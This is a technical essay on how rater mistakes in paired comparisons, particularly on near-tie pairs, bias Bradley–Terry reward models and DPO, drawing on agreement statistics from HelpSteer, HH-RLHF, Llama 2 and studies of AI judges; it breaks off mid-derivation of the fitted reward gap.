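# How rater errors on close comparisons bias reward models

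## Paired comparisons, reward models and rater errors

A reward model, in current practice a neural network, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, or sample many responses and keep the one with the top score. Most of the judgments used to train a reward model are paired comparisons, in which a rater, either a person or another AI system, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

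Raters get some comparisons wrong, and they tend to do so most often when the two responses are almost equally good. The standard statistical model behind reward models assumes a certain pattern of mistakes on these close comparisons. Mistakes that fit the pattern average out with more data, but mistakes that depart from it bias the fitted rewards however many comparisons the developer collects.

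### From comparisons to a reward

Each record in a comparison dataset contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these records like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people's judgments depend on instructions, time pressure and cultural context, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. A model of the data therefore has to give a probability for each choice.

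The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It gives every response a reward. The reward gap, d, is the reward of the first response minus that of the second, for the same prompt, and the rater picks the first response with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The link function turns the gap d between two rewards into a probability; here it is the logistic curve. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73, a gap of 2 gives 88 and a gap of 4 gives 98. A comparison with a gap close to zero is a near tie. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change d, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to an additive constant. Inverting the formula shows that the log-odds of the choice, log(P/(1−P)), equal d.

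To fit the model, one lets the network score both responses in a record and takes the predicted gap g, the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The log loss for the record is

−log[1 / (1 + exp(−g))].

The loss is about 0.05 when g is 3 and about 3.05 when g is −3. Training lowers the average loss over all records, so it mostly corrects pairs that the network still ranks the wrong way round. Suppose many raters compare the same two responses and a share p of them pick the first. The average loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals p, which happens at a gap of log(p/(1−p)), called the implied log-odds. This gap is 0.41 for a share of 60 per cent and 2.2 for a share of 90 per cent. A Bradley–Terry fit treats the implied log-odds as the reward gap, whatever process produced the share.

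Real datasets almost never have many raters per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, where 130 models had more than 1.7 million comparisons among them. A reward-model dataset with N responses often has only N/2 comparisons, so each response appears once. Fitting a reward model still works because the network computes rewards from features of the text and can apply what it learns from one pair to similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that if the labels follow Bradley–Terry and certain smoothness conditions hold, the estimated rewards converge to the true ones up to a constant.

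Their bound on the error in an estimated reward gap has p(1−p) in its denominator, so it grows very large when one response is almost always preferred. They conclude that raters should compare responses fairly close in reward, but raters are least reliable on those comparisons.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss directly to the language model, with no separate reward model. To score a response, it divides the probability the model now gives the response by the probability the starting model gave it, takes the log, and multiplies by a constant. The true reward also contains a term that depends only on the prompt, but that term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Because the labels enter through the same logistic curve, errors that distort a reward model's fitted gaps distort DPO's implied gaps in the same way.

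### The errors that Bradley–Terry already contains

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that explains why a rater might pick the response with the lower reward. Each response has a fixed utility, each rater perceives it with a personal bias, and the rater picks whichever response then looks better. The choice is random because it depends on which rater gets the pair. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If it follows a normal distribution, they follow the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model, whose link function has a slightly different shape.

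The same curve comes out of a description in which every such choice is plainly a mistake. Let one response really be better, and let the rater get the order wrong with probability

1 / (1 + exp(b|d|)),

where b is a positive number that stands for the rater's skill. At a gap of zero this is one half, and it falls as the gap grows. If d is positive, the rater picks the first response by being right, with probability 1 − 1/(1 + exp(bd)), which equals 1/(1 + exp(−bd)). If d is negative, the rater picks the first response by being wrong, and since |d| is then −d, that probability is again 1/(1 + exp(−bd)). Both cases give the Bradley–Terry formula with every reward multiplied by b. Less skilful raters shrink all the fitted gaps by one common factor and leave their order and their ratios untouched.

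Sun and colleagues used this rule to simulate an annotator. They treated an open-source reward model's scores as the truth, took prompts from two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and put 40,000 simulated labels in each training set. Raising b from 0.5 to 10 lowered the share of wrong labels from 38 to 5 per cent, a range they consider realistic for human annotation. Bradley–Terry reward models got worse as the errors increased, and more so than models trained as plain classifiers of single responses. Because the simulated labels obeyed Bradley–Terry at every value of b, the errors did not bias the reward models but made each label less informative, which a larger dataset can make up for.

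Rater skill (b) and the gap between responses (d) appear in the formula only as the product bd. A dataset from skilled raters who compared similar responses can therefore look just like one from careless raters who compared very different responses. This means the labels alone can't determine the scale of the rewards.

Errors of this kind are useful because their frequency is evidence of the size of the gap between two rewards. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 5. Raters who never erred would always put them in the right order, but they would give the same order if the rewards were 0, 4 and 5, so their labels would not distinguish the two cases. Raters with logistic errors and b equal to 1 choose the response worth 0 over the one worth 1 in 27 per cent of comparisons, but the response worth 1 over the one worth 5 in only 2 per cent.

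Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version for trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in a decision problem. If b is known, unlimited comparisons between trajectory fragments, made with logistic errors, determine the reward of everything that can occur. Error-free comparisons leave the reward more ambiguous because they show only how the fragments rank.

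Skalse and colleagues note that the result depends on the precise structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not have this property. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls reliance on noise of one specific shape "an undesirable crutch". The complaint seems fair as far as gap sizes go. Human mistakes have no particular reason to follow a logistic curve, and if they follow another, a Bradley–Terry fit will still convert their frequency into gaps by the logistic formula. Rater errors on near ties are therefore less of a concern in themselves, since the model allows for them, than errors beyond those the logistic curve accounts for or errors with a different shape.

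Preferences can depart from the model even when raters make no mistakes. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways this happens. Preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different quality decides each comparison. Groups of annotators can also want different things. In either case, a rater may report a preference perfectly, and correcting errors would not help.

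### A choice, then a flip

To study the extra errors one needs to write them down separately from the logistic ones. The model for this has two stages. The rater first forms a preference according to Bradley–Terry; let s be the probability, 1/(1 + exp(−d)), that it favours the first response. Then, with flip probability e, the label that enters the dataset is the opposite of that preference. The flip probability may depend on the size of the gap, |d|, and stays below one half. The recorded label favours the first response with probability

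(1 − e)s + e(1 − s) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(s − 1/2).

Flips thus pull the recorded share towards 50 per cent, multiplying its distance from 50 per cent by 1 − 2e. When e is one half, this factor is zero and the label holds no information, which is why one half is the upper limit on e.

"Error" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous description. It refers only to a flip, so a rater who picks the lower-reward response in the first stage has not made an error. The distinction is only a matter of definition, because nobody can tell from a single label at which stage it went wrong.

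Research on classifiers has long used this construction. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) draw a label from the true distribution, flip it with a probability that depends on the case, and derive the general form of the equation above. They single out noise that is highest where the clean label is most uncertain, which they think is a reasonable model of human annotation because harder cases should have noisier labels.

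Preference researchers more often keep the flip probability constant. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning simulated locomotion and robot tasks from comparisons, draws a Bradley–Terry choice and then reverses it with a fixed probability. Its experiments introduced one imperfection at a time. One simulated teacher made Bradley–Terry choices with no reversals, and another always knew the better behaviour but had 10 per cent of its labels reversed. Both kinds of error often worsened the performance of the two algorithms tested. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) gives raters both imperfections, drawing the skill constant between 0.1 and 10 and the flip probability between 0 and 20 per cent, to produce error rates mostly between 15 and 40 per cent.

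Rater error is uniform when the flip probability e is constant, and near-tie when e is highest at a gap d of zero and falls as the gap grows. The table shows the percentage of labels that favour the better response under each type of error, with e = 0.10 for uniform error and e = 0.30·exp(−|d|) for near-tie error. The near-tie numbers are only illustrative.

| Reward gap | No flips | Uniform error | Near-tie error |
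|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 60 | 58 |
| 1 | 73 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 88 | 80 | 85 |
| 4 | 98 | 89 | 98 |

Uniform error distorts the labels most visibly on easy comparisons, where the recorded share preferring the better response cannot exceed 90 per cent, however large the gap. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which tests robot learning with both kinds of simulated teacher, describes the Bradley–Terry teacher as unbiased though noisy on close comparisons, and says the teacher with random flips "injects labels that no reward function can explain".

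Near-tie error mainly distorts comparisons where the gap between the two responses is small but real. It pulls the recorded share of preferences for the better response towards 50 per cent, so the implied log-odds understate the true gap. It barely affects easy comparisons. The error rate is highest when the gap is exactly zero, but there it has no effect on the expected share, because raters are already equally likely to choose either response.

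Some simulations of "noise on hard pairs" do not produce near-tie error in this sense. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) concentrates its simulated mistakes on small differences by raising the temperature of a Bradley–Terry model. (The labels here indicate which of two preferences is stronger, so the differences are between gaps.) Raising the temperature is the same as lowering b, so the mistakes still follow the logistic curve, and a method can pass this test without being tested on any error that Bradley–Terry does not already include. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives the same two ways to describe an unreliable annotator, a probability of reporting the label that the scores imply or a multiplier on the score gap. Mistakes persist at gaps of any size under the reporting probability, but a rater with a low multiplier still gets very large gaps right.

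### Why an error in a label cannot be classical

Thurow (2025), in *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel*, gives the standard definitions of measurement error. A recorded value is the true value plus an error, which is classical if it is independent of the true value and averages zero, and non-classical otherwise. In a linear regression, classical error in the outcome makes estimates less precise, so they need more data, but they still converge to the right answer as long as the error is unrelated to the regression's residual. Non-classical error in the outcome biases the estimates. Thurow gives the example of reported income in a German survey, where the errors correlate negatively with earnings in the social security records.

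Classical measurement error averages to zero whatever the true value is, but errors in a yes-or-no label cannot, because their direction depends on the true label. If the label is 1 when the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, a true 1 can only be mislabeled as 0, an error of −1, and a true 0 can only be mislabeled as 1, an error of +1. When both kinds of mistake occur, the average error is therefore negative among the true 1s and positive among the true 0s. *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (2024) uses this argument to show that the classical assumption fails for any binary variable measured with error. *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018) gives the covariance between error and truth as −(m0 + m1)·P(0)·P(1), where m0 and m1 are the error rates among true 0s and true 1s, and P(0) and P(1) are the shares of each. This covariance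 is negative whenever there are errors.

Suppose raters truly prefer the first response in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and a tenth of the labels are reversed at random. The dataset loses 70 preferences for the first response and gains 30, so it shows 660. Even though the errors are random, they bias the share, and more data doesn't remove the bias. A million comparisons would show about 660,000 preferences for the first response instead of 700,000. *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models*, a US Census Bureau working paper, concludes more generally that misclassified outcomes bias both linear and non-linear models, even when every other variable is accurate.

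Near-tie error also depends on the explanatory variables. Under the two-stage model the average error at a given gap is e(1 − 2s), and both factors change with d, the quantity that the reward model is trying to estimate from the text. This dependence limits which corrections can be used. *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable* (Breunig and Martin, 2021) shows that one can recover a regression function up to an increasing transformation, which preserves its order but not its spacing. One condition for this result is that some explanatory variables affect the recorded outcome only through the true one. If the true outcome is the rater's preferred label, near-tie error breaks this condition, because the features of the two responses set the gap and the gap sets the chance of a flip. The choice probabilities still preserve order, because as a positive gap grows, s − 1/2 grows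 and 1 − 2e does not shrink, so the recorded share rises.

### Two meanings of a difficult comparison

So far, a hard comparison has meant a close one, but people also call a comparison hard when the responses differ greatly and the rater cannot see it. For example, two programs may look equally tidy while one has a subtle bug that corrupts data once a month. The choice would be easy for anyone who knew about the bug, but a rater with five minutes and no test suite may well choose at random or pick the program with the more confident explanation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

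*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) defines difficulty in this broader sense as a property of the item, separate from the annotator's habits and from temporary circumstances such as a bad labelling session. Even skilled, attentive people make mistakes on an ambiguous sentence or a blurred photograph. This definition does not tie difficulty to the reward gap.

The near-tie model ties the flip probability to the gap, so it leaves out large errors at large gaps. Differences that raters miss can even push the flip probability above one half, which breaks the requirement that it stay below that level. Suppose the correct program is better by a gap of 3, so that informed raters would choose it 95 per cent of the time. If the buggy program has better comments and only 40 per cent of actual raters choose the correct one, the two-stage formula needs a flip probability of 0.61. More labels of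 the same kind would make the wrong ranking more certain.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that choice probabilities alone cannot reveal whether a comparison is hard because the rewards are close or because raters miss much of the difference. In its model, the log-odds for a pair equal the reward gap times an attention factor, plus a default leaning unrelated to reward. If the factor and the leaning can vary freely from pair to pair, any set of rewards fits the data perfectly. Ruling out default leanings helps only a little, because a different attention factor for each pair can still offset any change in the size of a gap. For example, a 55 per cent share fits both a gap of 0.2 that raters see in full and a gap of 4 of which they notice a twentieth. Training a larger reward model or collecting more of the same labels will not distinguish these cases. Doing so requires a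 restriction on how attention varies, or evidence besides the choices.

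## How often raters disagree, and on which comparisons

A rater's judgment can't be checked when a dataset has only one label per pair, so the evidence on rater error comes from the few projects in which several people judged the same two responses, or one person judged them twice. The basic measure is the agreement rate, the share of repeated judgments that favour the same response. If raters must pick one of the two responses and do so at random, they agree half the time.

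### Overall agreement

Crowdworkers in the early RLHF projects agreed with each other only about 60 to 70 per cent of the time, according to Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. They cite Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarization at OpenAI and the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. Much of what follows is about the labels in the Anthropic dataset, known as HH-RLHF, because later studies reuse it so often.

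*TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports nearly 80 per cent agreement among its human annotators and contrasts this with a range of 60 to 75 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because *TaP*'s annotators could also declare a tie. A tie option spares annotators from guessing on close pairs and lowers the agreement expected from random answers.

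NVIDIA has published the most detailed figures, for its HelpSteer datasets. They are reported as weighted Cohen's κ, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The weighting penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so "much better" against "much worse" lowers κ far more than two opposite slight preferences. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators scored the helpfulness of each response separately. Their κ was 0.465 at first and 0.706 after the vendor reviewed every annotation at least twice.

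In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses. They rated one response slightly better, better or much better than the other, recorded as a number from −3 to 3. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. The raw ratings had a κ of 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar ratings for each pair, and dropping the 10 per cent of pairs where even these spread over more than two points, raised κ to 0.843. Dropping a further 22 per cent, whose average rating rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used similar rules in a much larger project, with more than 6,400 annotators and 40,476 pairs, and reports a κ of 0.890.

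Most of that improvement comes from removing ratings that disagreed. The filters may well produce better training data, but a κ of 0.89 measures agreement among the ratings left after filtering and is weak evidence of how often an annotator errs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed the individual annotations, including the ones that NVIDIA had filtered out. They inferred each annotator's HelpSteer2 preference from the difference between two helpfulness scores and got a κ of 0.389. For MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, they got 0.268.

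| Dataset and type of judgment | Ratings per pair | κ before filtering | κ after checks or filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | 3–5 | 0.465 | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2, differences between scores | 3–5 | 0.389 | – |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, direct choices | 3–5 | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, direct choices | 3–5 | – | 0.890 |
| MultiPref, direct choices with ties | 4 | 0.268 | – |

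### From agreement to an error rate

Under strong assumptions an agreement rate gives an error rate. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater, independently of the others, picks the wrong response with probability q. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = (1 − q)² + q² = 1 − 2q(1 − q).

The smaller root is q = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2. An agreement rate of 73 per cent implies that each rater errs about 16 per cent of the time. The early agreement rates of 60 to 70 per cent imply error rates of 28 to 18 per cent.

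This q counts every choice of the lower-reward response, including those the Bradley–Terry model already allows for, so it is not the flip probability e. Raters who follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with no flips, agree on 61 per cent of comparisons with a gap of 1 and 70 per cent of those with a gap of 1.5. The early agreement rates are therefore compatible with no flips.

The calculation also assumes that raters err independently. If two raters are each wrong with probability q and their errors have correlation c, the disagreement rate falls from 2q(1 − q) to 2q(1 − q)(1 − c). Raters who are wrong 30 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.36, agree on 73 per cent of pairs, the same rate as independent raters who are wrong 16 per cent of the time. Raters are likely to share errors when something misleads most of them in the same way, such as a confident tone or a bug they don't have time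 to find.

The formula also fails if people want different things. If 84 per cent of a population prefer the first response, 16 per cent prefer the second, and everyone reports their preference without error, two people drawn at random will again agree 73 per cent of the time.

The formula also understates the average error rate when error rates vary between comparisons. For example, if raters never err on half of the pairs and choose at random on the other half, they agree on 75 per cent of all pairs. The formula then gives an error rate of 15 per cent, but the true rate is 25 per cent. The formula always errs in this direction because disagreement rises less and less steeply as q approaches one half. An overall agreement rate therefore obscures errors on close comparisons, both because it averages them with easy cases and because the formula understates that average.

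Measuring each pair separately would avoid this but takes too many ratings. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate how many ratings it takes to estimate the share of raters who prefer a given response, within 10 percentage points and with 95 per cent confidence. A pair needs 97 ratings if raters split evenly and 35 if they split 90 to 10. Close pairs therefore need the most ratings, but datasets usually have only one rating per pair.

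### Agreement by strength of preference

A cheaper approach is to ask raters how strongly they prefer their choice and group the comparisons by their answers. Annotators for *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's language model, chose between two responses and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta collected more than a million comparisons and held out 1,000 from each batch to test its reward models. It counted a model as correct on a comparison when the model scored the annotator's choice higher. Accuracy fell from 80.7 per cent for the strongest preferences to 54.7 per cent for the weakest on the helpfulness data, and from 94.3 to 55.3 per cent on the safety data.

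*Llama 2* adds that human agreement is also higher on more distinct pairs, but gives no figures. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives figures from a very small sample. Its participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one that drew on stored facts about them and one that did not. Ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response 68 per cent of the time overall, and more often when they had first called it much better.

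| Strength of preference | Llama 2 helpfulness model matches label (%) | Llama 2 safety model matches label (%) | Same person agrees after three days (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly or much better | 80.7 | 94.3 | 73.9 (34 of 46) |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 | – |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 | 58.6 (17 of 29) |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 | – |

With so few repeats, the difference in the last column could be chance. The design is still valuable because each person's answers are compared with their own earlier ones, so differences of taste between people cannot explain the reversals. If each participant had a settled preference and slipped independently on each occasion, the agreement formula would give a slip rate of 29 per cent for slight preferences and 15 per cent for strong ones. These are probably overestimates, since participants could answer "about the same"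 the second time, which the study counts as a failure to agree.

The Llama 2 figures combine annotator errors with reward model errors. If the annotator is wrong with probability q and the model is independently wrong with probability u, they disagree with probability q + u(1 − 2q). This is at least q as long as the annotator is right more often than not, so the mismatch rate is an upper limit on the annotators' error rate. The limit is about 6 per cent for the strongest safety preferences and 19 per cent for the strongest helpfulness preferences. It is of little use for the weakest preferences, where it is 45 per cent, close to the 50 per cent error rate of random guessing.

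A constant flip probability would affect strong and weak preferences alike, so on the safety data it could be no higher than the limit of about 6 per cent. That is less than the 10 per cent that Lee and colleagues gave their simulated teacher. Most of the mismatches on weak preferences must therefore have another cause. However, Meta trained the reward models on labels from the same annotation project, so a mistake that the annotators shared and the model learned would not appear as a mismatch.

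Bradley–Terry raters would agree less on closer pairs even if they made no flips, so the falling rates do not prove near-tie error. At a gap of 1, raters with no flips agree 61 per cent of the time, and the illustrative near-tie error in the previous section's table lowers this to 56 per cent. Raters with no flips would also agree 56 per cent of the time at a gap of 0.75. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the size of the gap, and a strength rating gives at best the order of the gaps.

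Ratings may also depend on who collects them. In HelpSteer3, one vendor's annotators judged the general, science and code comparisons, and their ratings cluster around "better" in either direction. Ratings of the multilingual comparisons, which came from another vendor, cluster around no preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the models' answers to them more alike. If training explains the difference, "slightly better" stands for a different reward gap in different parts of the dataset.

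Filtering can even create the pattern a study is trying to measure. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses HelpSteer3 to test whether strong preferences predict another annotator's choice. It hides one rating at a time and, where the remaining annotators agree on a direction, checks whether the hidden rating has the same direction. It did 96.35 per cent of the time when the others' average strength was between 1 and 1.5, and exactly 100 per cent of the time in both higher bands.

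The two perfect scores follow from the dataset's filter. If two annotators favor the same response by an average of more than 1.5, at least one of them gave it a 2 or a 3. A third annotator who preferred the other response gave −1 or lower, which is at least three points away, and HelpSteer3 drops any pair whose ratings spread over more than two points. The only split that can pass the filter is one where two annotators rate one response "slightly better" and the third rates the other "slightly better". The study's counts imply 118 such splits among 2,467 pairs. These are real disagreements on close comparisons, but the filter removed any disagreements that involved stronger preferences, so the data cannot show how the frequency of disagreement changes with preference strength.

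HelpSteer2-Preference suggests, less directly, that raters err on close pairs. Its annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues give two possible reasons: stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour what they read last. Slight preferences account for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point difference, splitting 18.5 to 14.8 in favour of the second response, while stronger preferences split almost evenly, 23.1 to 21.7. If better models had written more of the second responses, the stronger preferences should have tilted at least as much, so the pattern looks more like an effect of reading order, mainly on close pairs. The effect is small, but annotators who read the responses in the same order would share it, so adding more annotators would not remove it.

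### Mistakes and differences of taste

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement is not error. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, but excluded pairs where everyone declared a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Total disagreement is higher because the definition excludes splits made up entirely of slight preferences, where one would expect most near-tie errors.

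Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Factual errors or broken output in a response | 14 | 24 |
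| Two different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |
| Refusal over safety | 16 | 0 |

They conclude that more than 75 per cent of disagreements involve matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and that individual preference explains most of them better than annotator error does. This is plausible for a request such as a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", but it is less secure as a measurement because they classified the responses and did not go back to the annotators. If an annotator skimmed two responses of different lengths and picked one carelessly, the pair would still count as a disagreement about verbosity. Even the row for factual errors records mistakes in the responses, which annotators may have missed or noticed and weighed differently.

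Having the same people judge the same pairs again would better separate differences in taste from careless or uncertain choices. Both lower agreement between people, but only careless or uncertain choices also make each person less consistent. A project that measured agreement between people and each person's consistency on the same pairs could attribute the difference between the two rates to taste. The ten returning participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contradicted themselves often enough to suggest that taste does not explain all disagreement, but each of them judged answers to their own queries, so the study has no rate of agreement between people for comparison.

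Zhang and colleagues found that in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator rated the first response significantly better and at least one rated the second significantly better. These annotators each saw a clear difference between the responses. Either they wanted different things, or one of them missed something important, like the bug in the program from the earlier example.

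A near tie can reflect strong disagreement as well as indifference. If half of all raters strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, the recorded share is 50 per cent and the implied log-odds are zero, just as if everyone were indifferent. A Bradley–Terry model has one reward per response, so it cannot distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. In practice, fitted models do not even give divided pairs a small reward gap. Zhang and colleagues found that the predicted gaps on these pairs resembled those on pairs where annotators agreed, whether the models were trained on majority votes or on every individual label.

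### Labels that a model disputes

Researchers without repeated labels have used models to look for errors. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when it conflicts with a classifier's predictions. They call the flagged share an estimated noise ratio.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged (%) |
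|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44 |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | People | 355,456 | 47.77 |

These ratios measure disagreement with a classifier, and for the last two datasets they are a poor guide to error. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 training pairs, so the count of 321,600 samples suggests that the program classified each response separately. That would fit Pan and colleagues' reward models, which learn from single responses. In that case, a good answer that lost to an excellent one is labeled "rejected", and a classifier given only the good answer will disagree with that label even though it is correct. The three datasets with low ratios have scores for individual responses, which such a classifier can predict far more easily.

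The agreement formula gives another reason to doubt that 39 per cent of HH-RLHF labels are wrong. If they were, independent raters would agree only 52 per cent of the time, well below the 60 to 70 per cent that Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite.

In a more careful comparison on the same dataset, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models and averaged the predicted gap in score between the two responses in each pair. The gap was negative when the models scored the response the annotator had rejected higher. They sorted the validation pairs by this gap into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6 per cent of pairs in the group with the highest gaps, but on only 54.4 per cent in the group with gaps closest to zero, barely above chance.

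In the group with the most negative gaps, where the reward models scored the rejected response much higher, GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4 per cent of the human labels. In one training example the researchers show, the question was how to study for a test, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one." over a paragraph of sensible advice. Closeness is unlikely to explain that label. Some of the disagreement in this group may instead reflect a bias toward long answers that GPT-4 and the reward models share, but the example shows that raters do make mistakes at large gaps.

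Lin and colleagues split 512 HH-RLHF pairs into fifths by the size of the gap, ignoring its sign, and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40 per cent of pairs and matched the human label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it was unanimous on more than half of the pairs and matched 83 per cent of the labels. It disagreed with the other 17 per cent, which fits the finding of Wang, Zheng and colleagues that some labels go against a wide gap. When pairs are grouped by the size of the gap alone, GPT-4 and the human labels disagree most often on close pairs. Neither study shows how much of that disagreement is human error, because GPT-4 is also less consistent on close pairs.

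### AI judges on close pairs

A researcher can test an AI judge for one kind of error without knowing the right answer by showing it the same two responses in both orders. If one response really is better and the judge changes its pick when the order changes, one of its two picks was wrong. A flip rate of 40 per cent therefore means an average error rate of at least 20 per cent over the two orders.

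Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran this test on closely matched summaries. Four language models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian at the same length, and four AI judges compared the summaries in pairs. When the judges had to choose, they reversed their verdict on 24 per cent of pairs in the best case and 53 per cent in the worst. The reversals were largely systematic, as the judge more often favoured the summary printed next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and page layout.

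Zarei and colleagues think the judge falls back on position when there is almost no difference in quality. That would be near-tie error in an AI rater, but their own check gives it little support. The pairs on which a judge reversed itself were barely more similar in wording and structure than the pairs on which it stayed consistent (mean text similarity of 0.876 against 0.868). However, similar wording is a poor measure of similar quality, because two summaries can match almost word for word while one has a wrong number, and two very different summaries can be equally good. Nearly all the pairs were close, so the study also can't show whether the reversals stop when one summary is clearly better.

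*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models as judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, which has a reference label for the better response. The judges reversed their verdicts on 31.5 to 50.4 per cent of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. Repeating a comparison in the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, so order alone caused the reversals. A judge's first verdict matched the reference 60 to 69 per cent of the time on pairs where it was consistent, and 47 to 51 per cent where it was not. Accuracy on the inconsistent pairs has to be near one half on average, because a judge that changes its answer is right in exactly one of the two orders. Even when a judge gave the same answer in both orders, it was wrong in about a third of cases.

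A reversal on JudgeBench shows that the judge is uncertain but does not show why. The responses may be close in reward, or the judge may have missed a large difference between them.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), the only direct comparison of AI and human raters by closeness, found that an AI judge kept its lead over people on close pairs. People chose between two arguments that were either close or clearly different. They agreed with one another on only 56 per cent of choices, while the judge matched their majority vote 72 per cent of the time. Compared with one person at a time, the judge came out ahead with a probability of 0.82 to 0.86, whether the gap was small or large. People were more consistent on the large-gap pairs, so the judge must have improved there too to keep the same lead. These results only measure the judge relative to people, and its absolute error rate could still be highest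 on close pairs. The study also used the judge's own ratings to decide which pairs were close.

High agreement among AI judges is weak evidence of accuracy because their errors can be correlated, which also makes the agreement formula fail. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90 per cent of comparisons, well above the figure for people. Models that learned from similar text can share a bias toward longer responses or a particular position on the page. If a developer always presents the responses in the same layout, a second judge may repeat the first one's mistake, making the label look more certain than it is.

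## How errors on close comparisons distort fitted reward gaps

A Bradley–Terry fit treats the recorded labels as correct. If the labels favour the better of two responses in 58 per cent of comparisons, the fitted gap is 0.31, the gap at which raters with no flips would produce that share. But if flips lowered the share from 62 per cent, the true gap is 0.5.

### The fitted gap for a single pair

As before, let s be the probability that the rater truly prefers the first response and e the flip probability. The recorded share that favours the first response is then

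p = e + (1 − 2e)s.

Under Bradley–Terry, 2s − 1 equals tanh(d/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Substituting this gives 2p − 1 = (1 − 2e)·tanh(d/2). The log-odds of any share p equal 2·artanh(2p − 1), where artanh is the inverse of tanh, so the implied log-odds at a true gap of d are

g(d) = 2·artanh[(1 − 2e)·tanh(d/2)].

For hand calculation it is easier to use the odds, which for a positive gap are

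exp(g) = [(1 − e)·exp(d) + e] / [e·exp(d) + 1 − e].

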